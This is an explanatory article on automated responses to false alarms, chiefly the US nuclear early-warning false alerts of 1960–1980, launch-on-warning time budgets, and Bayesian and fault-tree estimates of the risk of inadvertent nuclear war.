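# Automated emergency responses to false alarms in nuclear forces, infrastructure and markets

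## What is an automated response to a false alarm?

Strategic Air Command ran the United States' nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. In the early hours of 3 June 1980, a screen at its headquarters showed two missiles heading for the country, and then 200. Within two minutes, the command had ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. No missiles were coming. A minicomputer at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, had begun putting random 2s into a message that should have contained only zeros, as Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

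A false alarm is a warning of a threat that does not exist or is far less serious than reported. An automated response is an action that a system takes on a warning without a person approving that particular action. Engineers build such systems mostly because some dangers develop faster than people can respond. A reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down when a measurement crosses a set limit, a relay cuts a faulty power line out of the grid, and a trading program sells when a price falls far enough. Nuclear forces also depend on machines, above all the satellites, radars and computers of the early-warning system, which detect and report a possible missile attack. This system supplies information to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which consists of the people, procedures and equipment through which a state receives warnings, decides on nuclear use and sends orders.

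A duty controller ordered the bomber force's response in June 1980, so it was not strictly automatic. But Hart and Goldwater (1980) reported to the Senate, in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, that his instructions were to alert the crews on any indication of a missile attack. The command only later told its duty officers to compare NORAD's data with data straight from the sensors, under most conditions, before acting. An officer who must act on any indication adds little to an automatic alarm, so what a person can change matters more than whether a person is present.

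A person can have roughly three roles in an automated response. She may have to approve the action before it happens, she may be able to veto it, or she may only watch. A veto amounts to watching when the machine acts faster than she can think, or when her only evidence is the machine's own output. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, use "supervised autonomy" for a machine that performs its task under human supervision and "full autonomy" for one that runs for a time without supervision. They also warn of automation bias, in which users surrender their judgment to the system in a crisis.

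### From detection to recall

A warning goes through detection, classification, decision and action, and then, if it proves wrong, through an attempt at recall.

Machines do almost all of the detection. US satellites pick up the heat of a burning rocket motor, and some minutes later ground radars track the object itself. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 instruction, possibly since replaced, from US Strategic Command, which succeeded Strategic Air Command in running the nuclear forces. The instruction describes detection as picking out a launch from background noise such as the aurora, solar glare and interference. People mostly monitor this stage, though they may control what the station sends out. At the stations that warn US forces abroad of shorter-range missiles, an operator in peacetime must take two separate actions to release a warning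 message, which guards against slips. In a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce that to one.

Classification determines whether the event is a threat. Software and analysts check where the missile came from and where it is heading, and they compare readings from different kinds of sensors. The US military calls this comparison "dual phenomenology". If a satellite mistakes another hot object for a rocket, radar should show no matching track. A person can overrule the machine's finding at this step. In June 1980, the officers on duty saw that no satellite or radar had detected a launch, and they suspected an error from the start.

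In 1980, more senior people joined the decision at each stage. Duty officers first held a "missile display conference" by telephone. If the commander of NORAD thought a threat possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A "missile attack conference" would have brought in the president, but Hart and Goldwater noted that none had ever taken place. Only the president can approve a nuclear launch. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), the president may take advice but needs nobody's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order.

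Military preparations can begin before an alert reaches the highest level. Strategic Air Command could ready its bombers on its own authority, and calling a conference was enough to trigger further preparations. During the alert of 3 June, the Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference partly to close the matter and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for takeoff because the conference had met, and it took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. People carried out every step, but the procedure continued after the threat had been ruled out, much as a program might.

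Recall is the attempt to take back the warning or the action. It cannot undo irreversible steps that people or machines have already taken. Hayes found that a station that releases a false report must immediately send a cancellation message, and may have to switch off its own transmissions until someone has fixed the fault. Civilian systems also send cancellations. On 26 June 2026, phones in the United Arab Emirates sounded a siren and warned of "potential missile threats", and a second message soon told people to disregard the first. The authorities blamed a technical malfunction in the early-warning system, according to CNA's *UAE apologises for 'incorrect' missile alerts*. Residents had good reason to believe the warning, because the country had lived through months of real attacks and the Associated Press' *Missile alert goes off in Dubai* (2026) recorded a suspected Iranian drone strike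 on a tanker off Oman the day before.

### Where false alarms come from

Between October 1979 and June 1980, US officers held four threat assessment conferences, and Hart and Goldwater give the cause of each. A single faulty chip caused the June 1980 conference, and test data mistaken for real data caused the one in November 1979. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified US documents, software simulating a Soviet attack had somehow passed from a test into the live display in November. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the precise failure could not be reproduced. The Archive describes newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong tape as a distortion.

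The other two were real but harmless events that looked like something worse. In October 1979 a radar mistook a rocket body falling out of orbit for a missile launched from a submarine. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and the computed path of one made it look more threatening than it was.

Misread natural events also cause false alarms. The satellites detect missiles by their heat, and some natural phenomena in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar signatures. None of these led to a threat assessment conference in the period that Hart and Goldwater covered, presumably because officers resolved them at a lower level.

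The newest source of false alarms is fabricated or machine-generated information. Someone may forge the evidence, or a model may infer a threat that the evidence does not support. Horowitz and colleagues describe attacks in which an adversary feeds a neural network doctored data, which the network misidentifies with high confidence. In 2019 they knew of no full remedy. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, argues that AI may be good at detecting a launch and still misjudge whether it is a threat, because that depends on political and military context the system may lack.

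The distinction matters because each source of false alarms gets past different checks. Comparing two kinds of sensor exposes a broken chip or a patch of glare. It does little when a real rocket is launched for a harmless purpose, because satellites and radars will both report the launch correctly. A competent forger would try to fool both.

### Two kinds of error, and two kinds of failure

The opposite of a false alarm is a missed alarm, a real threat that the warning system fails to report. Designers can trade one against the other by making the system more or less sensitive, but with given sensors and a given amount of time they cannot drive both to zero. The 2011 instruction concedes as much: operators can adjust the rate of anomalous reports and never eliminate it. (How likely a given alarm is to be real depends also on how rare attacks are.)

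The right balance between false alarms and missed threats depends on the time available and on what people will do with the warning. For missiles aimed at forces in the field, which arrive within minutes, US commanders chose what they call "assured" warning. They want the report as fast as possible and accept more false ones, since troops who take shelter for nothing have lost little. For an attack on the United States itself, the same instruction requires warning that is "timely, accurate, continuous, unambiguous". Hayes finds that insistence "often misleading if not delusional", which seems fair, since the instruction also sets out procedures for false, duplicate and mislabelled reports. The two errors are also linked, because repeated false alarms can lead people to ignore a real one. Brown told Carter he was determined to prevent this.

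A fail-safe system is designed so that a fault leads to the less dangerous state. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so a power cut lets the rods fall in and stops the chain reaction. The US bomber force had a fail-safe procedure called "Positive Control", which President Eisenhower approved in 1958, according to the National Security Archive. Bombers could take off on a warning and head for their targets, but they turned back at a set point unless they received an order to continue, so they would also turn back if their radios failed.

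Fail-deadly design reverses this by making the loss of leaders or communications lead to retaliation, so that an enemy gains nothing by destroying the command first. The Soviet Perimeter system is the usual example. The drawback is that a fault that looks like the loss of the leadership makes a launch more likely.

Both designs depend on the difference between reversible and irreversible actions. Brown relies heavily on this distinction in his memorandum. Strategic Air Command started bomber engines even when it knew the data were ambiguous, because a bomber caught on the ground would be lost, while an engine could be switched off again. Brown promised Carter that safeguards would prevent "irreversible actions" on inconclusive data. This rule seems sensible as long as the other side does not mistake the reversible steps for preparations to attack.

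### Launch on warning and its time budget

Launch on warning puts an irreversible action under the most severe time pressure. It means firing nuclear weapons after sensors report an attack but before the incoming weapons explode. US documents usually call it "launch under attack". The reason for it is that missiles in silos cannot move. If the president waits for explosions to confirm the attack, many of those missiles may be destroyed, and perhaps the means of commanding the rest.

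A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) estimates how those minutes would go in one scenario. Blair was an outside expert on US nuclear command.

| Minutes after the Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A US satellite detects the heat of the rocket |
| 4 | Early-warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in a threat |
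| 4–9 | At medium or high confidence, staff notify the president and call in advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles and the teams confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president chooses an option and proves his or her identity with a code |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon's war room prepares and sends the order |
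| 20–22 | Launch crews authenticate it, then target and unlock the missiles |
| 22–27 | US land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode in the United States |

On this schedule, the last missile launches at about the minute the first warhead lands, so a president who took five more minutes would be launching from silos already under attack. The briefing also comes before the radars have confirmed anything, so deliberation begins with satellite data alone.

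The Congressional Research Service estimates that the president would have less than 10 minutes to decide, Blair's schedule gives about seven, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit group, allows two or three at best. Much of the difference may come from what each estimate counts. If radars confirm the attack only at minute 15, Blair's schedule also leaves the president about two minutes to decide with all the available information. The time needed to carry out the order is less disputed. A 1975 RAND report, among the documents released by the National Security Archive (2019), put it at about seven minutes from the president's decision to missiles at high altitude. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in 15 minutes instead of 30, which on Blair's timings is before the president would have finished deliberating.

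Critics argue that the option to launch quickly is itself dangerous, because a president without it would have to wait for better information. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, defenders reply that the president can wait anyway, since submarines might survive an attack, and that no adviser today would be likely to read an ambiguous signal as an all-out strike. The Heritage Foundation's *Our ICBMs Are Not On “Hair Trigger” Alert* adds that the missiles can fly quickly but still need a presidential order. These points are true, and they answer the charge that a sensor fault could fire a missile by itself. They are a weaker answer to the worry about the president, who has only minutes to decide whether to use the option.

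Machines already do much of the work before that point. Agahi describes current US early warning as semi-automated, with computers helping to detect and track launches while people interpret the data and assess the threat. Automation is moving further into classification. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to filter out false missile tracks by an object's speed, shape and altitude. Launch decisions officially remain with people. In November 2024 China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, interviewed for War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), call this step valuable but only a beginning. The agreement still allows software to shape almost everything the president hears before deciding.

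### What a mistake costs

When a reactor shuts down unnecessarily, its owner loses output, the equipment suffers some wear, and grid operators have to find the power elsewhere. Plant staff can restart it, usually after hours or days. Failing to shut down in a real emergency could wreck the plant and contaminate the land around it. Because that harm would be so much greater, engineers let the machine shut the reactor down before anyone investigates the alarm.

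A mistaken sell order is harder to classify. Once a buyer has taken the other side, the seller cannot simply withdraw, although exchanges cancel some trades made at clearly erroneous prices. The loss is financial, and a single firm may be able to bear it. But the sale also moves the price, which triggers other programs that treat it as a warning, and cancelling the first trade does not undo all the effects that followed.

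A missile launch order cannot be reversed once it has gone out, according to Blair, whom the Congressional Research Service quotes. Launching in response to a false alarm would kill people on a vast scale and would very probably provoke the attack that the alarm had wrongly indicated. If the warning is true, the loss from waiting is also large, but smaller than it seems during the 30 minutes. The country would lose land-based missiles and perhaps much of its command system, but would probably still have its submarines.

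## How likely is an alarm to be real, and when is acting on it justified?

Whether to act on an alarm depends on how likely it is to be real and on how much harm would come from acting on a false alarm or ignoring a real one. The likelihood is easy to overestimate. A sensor that detects 99% of attacks can still be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm if attacks are so rare that other events trigger it far more often.

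### Rare attacks and Bayes' rule

The starting point is the base rate, meaning how often the threat really occurs, before anyone considers a warning. Bayes' rule combines the base rate with the evidence of the alarm. The chance that an attack and an alarm both happen equals the chance of an attack times the chance that an attack sets off the alarm. It also equals the chance of an alarm times the chance that the alarm is real. Setting the two products equal and dividing gives

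P(attack | alarm) = P(attack) × P(alarm | attack) ÷ P(alarm)

where the bar means "given". For rare events it is simpler to count the alarms one would expect in some period. If p is the probability of an attack in that period, d the share of attacks that the sensor detects and f the expected number of false alarms, then

probability that an alarm is real ≈ pd ÷ (pd + f)

In an invented example, an attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year, and a sensor detects 99% of attacks but also produces five serious false alarms a year. Over 100,000 years, there would be about 100 attacks, of which the sensor would catch 99, and 500,000 false alarms. About one alarm in 5,000 would be real. Better detection barely helps, since catching every attack would add only one real alarm to the 99. Cutting false alarms to one a year helps more, but still only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real.

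Now suppose the chance of an attack during a crisis month is 10%. The expected number of real alarms that month is 0.099, and the expected number of false ones, still at five a year, is about 0.42. An alarm is then real about 19% of the time, even though the sensor is no more accurate than before. A duty officer who doubts an alarm in a quiet year and a president who takes the same alarm very seriously in a crisis can therefore both be reasoning well, although the alarm in the crisis is still probably false.

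These results depend heavily on the inputs. If the chance of an attack in the crisis month is 1% instead of 10%, the 19% falls to about 2%. The false-alarm rate would probably rise in a crisis, because both sides move forces and hold exercises, which can trigger more false alarms. If the rate doubled, the 19% would fall to about 11%. The chance of an attack is the most important input, but it has to be a judgment because nobody can measure it. No country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack.

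### What a second sensor adds

Suppose a radar also detects 99% of attacks and repeats only 1% of the satellite's false alarms. If both report an attack in the crisis month, the chance that it is real rises to about 96%. But if the two share a weakness that makes the radar repeat half of the false alarms, the chance is only about 32%. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault makes several supposedly independent sensors or safeguards fail together.

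| Illustrative case | Real alarms expected | False alarms expected | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year, one sensor | 0.00099 | 5 | 0.02% |
| Ordinary year, two sensors, 1% of false alarms repeated | 0.00098 | 0.05 | 2% |
| Crisis month, one sensor | 0.099 | 0.42 | 19% |
| Crisis month, two sensors, 1% repeated | 0.098 | 0.004 | 96% |
| Crisis month, two sensors, 50% repeated | 0.098 | 0.21 | 32% |

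The independent radar is 99 times as likely to report a missile when there is one as when the satellite is wrong, so its report multiplies the odds of an attack by 99. If the two sensors share the weakness, its report only doubles the odds. An empty radar screen is informative in both cases, because the radar would miss a real attack only 1% of the time. It cuts the crisis figure from 19% to about 0.2% if the sensors are independent, and to about 0.5% if they share the weakness. A common cause of error therefore reduces the value of a confirming report much more than that of an empty screen. In June 1980, officers relied on the second kind of evidence when they saw that the sensors themselves had detected nothing.

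A shared weakness can also lie in how sensor data is passed on or combined. In the 1980 system that Hart and Goldwater described, the satellites and the coastal radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles fed all four main command posts directly. Every other warning radar reported only to NORAD, which analysed the data and passed on the result. For a land-based missile coming over the Arctic, the other three posts therefore depended on NORAD's computers for the radar data they needed to check the satellite warning. Jamestown's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* raises a related concern that China's interest in fusing data from different kinds of sensor, and optimism there that AI can tell real alarms from false ones, could undermine independent confirmation. If a program merges the readings before anyone compares them, a single error can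 look like agreement between sensors.

NORAD's rule for combining evidence could produce a "high-confidence" assessment when an attack was unlikely. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Blair's account that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive signs from any two justified high confidence. In a tense enough crisis, intelligence already counted as one positive sign, so a single false alarm from a satellite or radar was enough. With the invented numbers above, Bayes' rule gives a 19% probability of a real attack after one sensor alarm in a crisis, and 2% after two in a quiet year. NORAD's rule would label both "high confidence". A crisis does make an attack more likely, so it should raise the base rate in the calculation rather than count as a separate positive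 sign. NORAD also considered treating the unexplained loss of a sensor during a crisis as a sign of attack, so an ordinary breakdown could count as evidence.

The pattern of an alarm is also evidence of whether it is real. *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) recounts how Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who judged an alarm false in 1983, later explained that people don't start a war "with only five missiles". A malfunction is far more likely than an attack to produce a five-missile pattern. This reasoning is sound as long as its assumption about how the enemy would begin is correct, but a small first salvo aimed at the leadership would look much like a malfunction.

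### The threshold for acting

Let q be the probability that the threat is real, F the cost of acting wrongly and M the cost of failing to act on a real threat. Acting brings an expected loss of (1 − q)F, because it does harm only if the alarm is false. Holding back brings an expected loss of qM. Acting is the better choice when qM is larger than (1 − q)F, which rearranges to

q > F ÷ (F + M)

Both losses are differences between acting and not acting. M therefore includes only the damage that acting would have prevented. Most of the damage from an attack might happen whatever the response. Anyone who counts every destroyed city in M will get a threshold close to zero and conclude that almost any alarm justifies a launch.

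An alarm can justify shutting down a reactor even if it is probably false. If failing to shut down in a real emergency is 10,000 times as bad as a needless shutdown, shutting down is justified when the chance of a real emergency is above about 0.01%. An alarm that is real once in 5,000 times (0.02%) is above that threshold, even though most of the shutdowns it triggers would be unnecessary.

For a nuclear launch by a state whose submarines would survive an attack, the ratio is reversed, with F larger than M. F includes millions of people killed for nothing and the harm from retaliation, which would make F very large even for a leader who cared nothing for foreign civilians. M includes the loss of silo missiles that a prompt launch would have used, and perhaps the damage those missiles could have prevented by destroying enemy weapons still on the ground. If F is 99 times M, the threshold is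 99%, so even the crisis alarm confirmed by two independent sensors, at 96%, falls short.

A state that doubts its forces would survive an attack has a larger M. If M equals F, the threshold drops to 50%, and the 96% alarm is well above it. Horowitz and colleagues similarly predict that the states most worried about their ability to retaliate will be the most willing to tolerate the risks of automation.

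Defenders of prompt launch could object that this calculation ignores deterrence. A visible readiness to launch may discourage attacks, so they might become more likely if a state gave it up. A Hudson Institute study of the debate treats this as a standing tension between "Type A" risks of deliberate nuclear use and "Type B" risks of accident. The objection is fair, but it mostly supports appearing ready to launch. Once an alarm has sounded, deterrence has already worked or failed, so it gives no reason to fire on a 19% chance that the attack is real. It is harder to say whether a threat stays credible if the state making it would not carry it out.

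### What waiting is worth

The threshold compares acting now with never acting, but there is usually a third option, waiting for better evidence. Suppose a wrong response does harm F and failing to act on a real attack does nine times as much, so the threshold is 10%. The crisis alarm from a single sensor has a 19% chance of being real, which is above the threshold. But acting on it at once has an expected loss of about 0.81F, because the alarm is probably false. Waiting for the independent radar, and acting only if it also detects an attack, cuts the expected loss to about 0.03F plus any harm from the delay if the attack is real. Waiting is therefore better here unless the delay would lose more than about 45% of the benefit of a prompt response. If the sensors share the weakness described above, that break-even point falls to about 22%.

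Waiting for more evidence is worthwhile only if it could change the decision. It wouldn't help a president who would hold fire, or launch, whatever the radar showed. Waiting also uses up time to decide, and how much this matters depends on the type of missile. In *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Marsh (1985) calculated how much time a president would have, allowing three minutes to carry out a launch order. The second type of sensor would detect a land-based missile roughly three to seven minutes after the first. Even if the second detection was slow, waiting for it would cut the president's time only from about 20 minutes to about 17. With a submarine-launched missile that arrives in 12 minutes, waiting would leave two and a half minutes at best and none at worst. She thought six minutes was a more realistic allowance for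 the launch, which would leave the president even less time to decide.

Confirming an alarm takes up little of the available warning time if the suspected attack is from land-based missiles, but much of it if the missiles would come from submarines close to the coast. A state whose own submarines would survive an attack can wait for confirmation in either case.

### What the American counts contain

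The invented example used five serious false alarms a year, but the real record is harder to reduce to one number. Marsh obtained NORAD's counts of warning conferences for 1977 to 1983.

| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Missile display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
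| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

The routine conferences covered non-threatening launches, other heat sources and changes to the sensors. None of the 999 conferences on possible threats concerned a real attack. Only six alarms went as far as a threat assessment conference, and none led to a missile attack conference. The yearly rate of false alarms is therefore a little under one if we count threat assessment conferences, about 140 if we count conferences on possible threats, and more than 2,500 if we count routine conferences.

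Marsh attributes the rising count of possible threats to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests, and a change in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's criteria for calling a conference. For the same reasons, the counts are a poor guide to any later period.

Marsh used the last column to estimate how often false alarms could lead to war. She called launching on one type of sensor "launch-on-warning" and waiting for two types "launch-under-attack", which she described as US policy. She counted six threat assessment conferences in six years, or one false alarm a year, though her table covers seven years, which makes little difference. If a president were willing to launch on one type of sensor, the expected wait for an accidental war could be as short as one year.

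With two sensors, a mistaken launch would require a second false alarm while the first was still active. A land-based missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and launching in response takes three, so the second alarm must come within 27 minutes. If alarms arrive independently at one a year, the chance of that is 27 minutes divided by the minutes in a year, or about 0.00005. Marsh concluded that such a coincidence would take at least 19,467 years to occur, on average.

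The figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that the two sensors produce false alarms independently. The wait would be about 100 years if just 1% of false alarms reached both sensors through a common cause, and two years if half of them did. The method also makes short-range submarine attacks look safer, because there are fewer minutes in which a second alarm could coincide with the first. It does not account for officers having less time to disprove either alarm.

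Marsh's reading of the six cases is doubtful too. She wrote that the sensor site had no indication of a launch in any of them, but Hart and Goldwater traced two to objects that the sensors did detect. Odom's White House memorandum, *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980), records a real launch in the Soviet exercise of March 1980, with a projected path that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. A second sensor would have confirmed the launch.

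### Alarms that outlast the time to decide

Under launch on warning, a false alarm does no harm if officers disprove it before leaders must decide whether to launch, but one that lasts longer could lead to a launch. In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) used NORAD's data to estimate a chance of about 50% that a long crisis would produce a false alarm serious enough to set off a nuclear strike.

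The 50% therefore applies only to a long crisis under a launch-on-warning posture. Barrett and colleagues point out that Wallace and his co-authors never estimated how likely such a crisis was. Marsh had already criticised an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey, two of those co-authors, because it counted every missile display conference on a possible threat as a false alarm and made retaliation automatic once time ran out, even though a president can always decline to fire.

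Barrett and colleagues later included a version of the same mechanism in their own model. They assume that if alarms take y minutes to resolve on average, the share still unresolved after w minutes is e^(−w/y). Drawing on the earlier work, they put y between one and six minutes, with 3.5 most likely. The chance that an alarm outlasts the deadline for a decision is very sensitive to y. At the 1983 rate, a 30-day crisis would bring about 21 possible-threat conferences. If leaders have ten minutes, the chance that at least one alarm lasts longer is roughly 70% with a 3.5-minute average, 0.1% with a one-minute average and 98% with a six-minute average. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the exponential curve more for mathematical convenience than because of data.

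### An annual probability of inadvertent war

Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate the probability of the whole chain from false alarm to launch for the United States and Russia, including the chance of a crisis. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must combine to produce a failure. In calm periods, a false alarm leads to a launch only if it reaches the level of a threat assessment conference, goes to the leader as an apparent attack, and the leader decides to launch. In a crisis, a lesser alarm that nobody resolves in time can also reach the leader. The tree also has a branch for nuclear terrorism that resembles an attack by the other country, but it added little to the estimated risk.

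In the model, false alarms arrived at random at a steady average rate. Each of the 10,000 runs drew every uncertain input from a range. The alarm rates came from NORAD's counts for 1977 to 1983. The yearly chance of a crisis ranged from 0 to 6%, with a most likely value of 2%, equivalent to one Cuban missile crisis in 50 years. Each simulated crisis lasted 13 to 30 days.

In the 2013 preprint, the yearly probability of inadvertent war has a mean of 2%, a median of 0.9%, and a 90% range of 0.02% to 7%. Under a second set of assumptions, which rules out a launch on a false alarm in calm periods, the mean falls to 1%, the median to 0.3%, and the range becomes 0.001% to 5%. About half of the mean estimate therefore depends on assuming that a leader might act on a false alarm in a calm period.

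The evidence for that supposition is very thin. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) bases its distribution for the chance that a leader launches in calm conditions on the one relevant case they found, the Norwegian rocket that Russia briefly took for a possible attack in 1995. The leader did not launch. If every probability between 0 and 1 is assumed to be equally likely at the start, one decision not to launch gives an average launch probability of one in three. They found no cases for a crisis, so they kept the full range from 0 to 1, which averages one in two. If the calm figure were one in thirty instead, the risk from calm conditions would fall tenfold, and nothing in the historical record could establish which figure is right.

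In their tests, the inputs that mattered most included the launch probabilities, the decision times, the number of threat assessment conferences and the share of alarms that concern land-based rather than submarine-launched missiles. They had set that share, too, anywhere from 0 to 1. They also assumed that Soviet and Russian warning systems behaved like American ones. Because NORAD had stopped publishing the figures in the mid-1980s, they assumed that the rates from around 1980 still held three decades later. Podvig (2025) has since studied the Russian side directly in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*.

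In the model, halving the rate of false alarms cuts the estimated risk by less than half. Fewer past alarms provide weaker evidence that officers stop alarms before they reach the leader, so the estimated chance that the next one gets through is higher. This effect comes from the limits of what analysts know, and it would be a bad reason to tolerate faulty sensors.

The absence of a war does little to narrow the range. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without one is enough to reject, at the usual 95% level, only a yearly risk above 8%, which is higher than the top of their own 90% range. With a steady 2% yearly risk, the chance of no war in those years would be 47%. They also noted that an earlier estimate by Martin Hellman, an engineer who has long studied the risk of nuclear war, was around 1% a year. His figure covers nuclear war from every cause, though, and they had borrowed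 his estimate of how often crises occur, so the agreement is partly due to a shared input.

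## What stopped past nuclear false alarms?

Any estimate of the risk of accidental war depends on guesses about how officers and leaders respond to an alarm. Five false alarms between 1960 and 1995 show how some of them responded. In at least three, the strongest evidence against the alarm was that a second set of sensors had detected nothing. People still had to decide which set to believe, and much of the disagreement over how close these cases came to war is about how much credit those people deserve.

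### The Moon over Greenland, 1960

On 5 October 1960, a radar at Thule in Greenland reported a missile attack. The radar was part of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a northern chain meant to give the United States about 15 minutes' warning. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* reports that the radar signalled dozens of missiles. The article cites the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, for the claim that NORAD went to its maximum alert level. Officials then worked out that the radar had detected the Moon rising over Norway.

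A radar measures distance by the time an echo takes to return. An echo from a missile 5,000 kilometres away takes about a thirtieth of a second, and one from the Moon takes about two and a half seconds. If the radar has sent more pulses in the meantime, it can match the Moon's echo to a later pulse and register an object as close as a missile would be.

The public record of this case is thin. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, covers it in one sentence of its overview, which says that people quickly understood the report to be false. It mentions no movement of forces, which is a reason for some caution about the "maximum alert". The United States had no missile-warning satellites in service in 1960, so nobody could check the radar against a different kind of sensor. The obvious fix is to program the Moon's position into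 the radar system, but that requires someone to anticipate that the Moon could cause a false alarm.

### Test data on the live display, November 1979

By 1979, the United States had both satellites and radars. On 9 November, software simulating a mass Soviet attack fed the live warning displays at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to a posting by the National Security Archive. Wright (2015) writes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that what the screens showed matched an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the data were false, so they began the procedures for responding to a mass raid.

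Defense Secretary Brown explained to President Carter how officers recognized the false alarm, in a report attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (1979) by William Odom, military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon also received some data straight from the sensors. The radars that should have been tracking the missiles were working normally and had found nothing, and the satellites were also working and showed no launches. Officers at both posts noticed discrepancies within 60 seconds, and a threat assessment conference judged the warning false in under six minutes.

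In the meantime, ten fighters took off, as did the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, without the president on board. Accounts disagree about whether the nuclear forces raised their alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear force had raised its alert. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes missile crews strapping themselves into their chairs, which they could have done without a formal change of alert. Brown's account is probably more reliable on what commanders ordered, though he had a reason to reassure the president.

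His timeline is also open to doubt. According to the Archive's later posting, NORAD concluded eight minutes after the missiles appeared that an attack was under way. Yet NORAD's briefers told Senator Hart that they had thought a false alarm very likely almost from the start. Different people in the same command post may have believed different things. At least one official account was wrong. The Department of State (1979) told the US mission at NATO in a telegram that the fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert, but the Archive reports that the political scientist Scott Sagan found there had been no such alert.

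The best-known story about this alarm may describe a different one. Robert Gates, a former National Security Council official who later ran the CIA, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Odom called a third time, a minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone Carter, to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 collection dates these calls to 9 November. But Odom also took part in night-time alarms on 3 June 1980 and on 3 October 1979, the subject of the Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). The figure of 2,200 closely resembles the numbers the faulty chip produced in June.

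On 6 March 1980, despite the repairs made after the November alarm, test data again went out as real. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) traces this to an operator in Australia who put a switch in the wrong position on a mistaken instruction from the United States. No forces moved, because everyone involved had received 72 hours' notice of the test and was on a shared telephone line. Eight days later, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that four months of investigation had not settled whether a person, a computer or both had caused the November alarm. He wrote that, whatever the cause, "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition.

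NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before November, but was refused for lack of funds. It got a separate test centre, outside its mountain headquarters, only after the alarm.

### A faulty chip, June 1980

The faulty chip of June 1980 produced a much less convincing attack. It first caused false readings on 28 May, when Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds while the Pentagon's alternate command post showed 9,000. Nobody acted on those figures. On 3 June the false data came and went for about half an hour. According to the Department of Defense memorandum, Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,020 missiles after six minutes. After twelve minutes the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles, and then 220 that had supposedly already landed.

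Officers at every command post dismissed the data within minutes. The sensors showed no launch, and Hart and Goldwater give two other reasons: the numbers followed no sensible sequence, and the displays at different posts showed different attacks. Those two reasons were judgements about whether the display made sense, but a fairly simple program could have made them.

NORAD's own screens received warning data by another route and stayed clear, and its staff could not see what their equipment was sending to everyone else. When Strategic Air Command telephoned about the missiles, NORAD could only answer that it had no sign of any. By then bomber crews were starting their engines, and the president's airborne command post later taxied into position for take-off. Strategic Air Command ended its alert 33 minutes after the first false display.

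Engineers then added an automatic interrupt meant to recognise and stop the error. Three days later, NORAD ran the same equipment in the same configuration to reproduce the fault. The fault returned, and the interrupt failed to stop it. Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,000 missiles, the crews started their engines again, and the alert lasted 17 minutes. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that the president's command post did not move this time. Of the events in these records, this was the closest to a real trial of an automated check.

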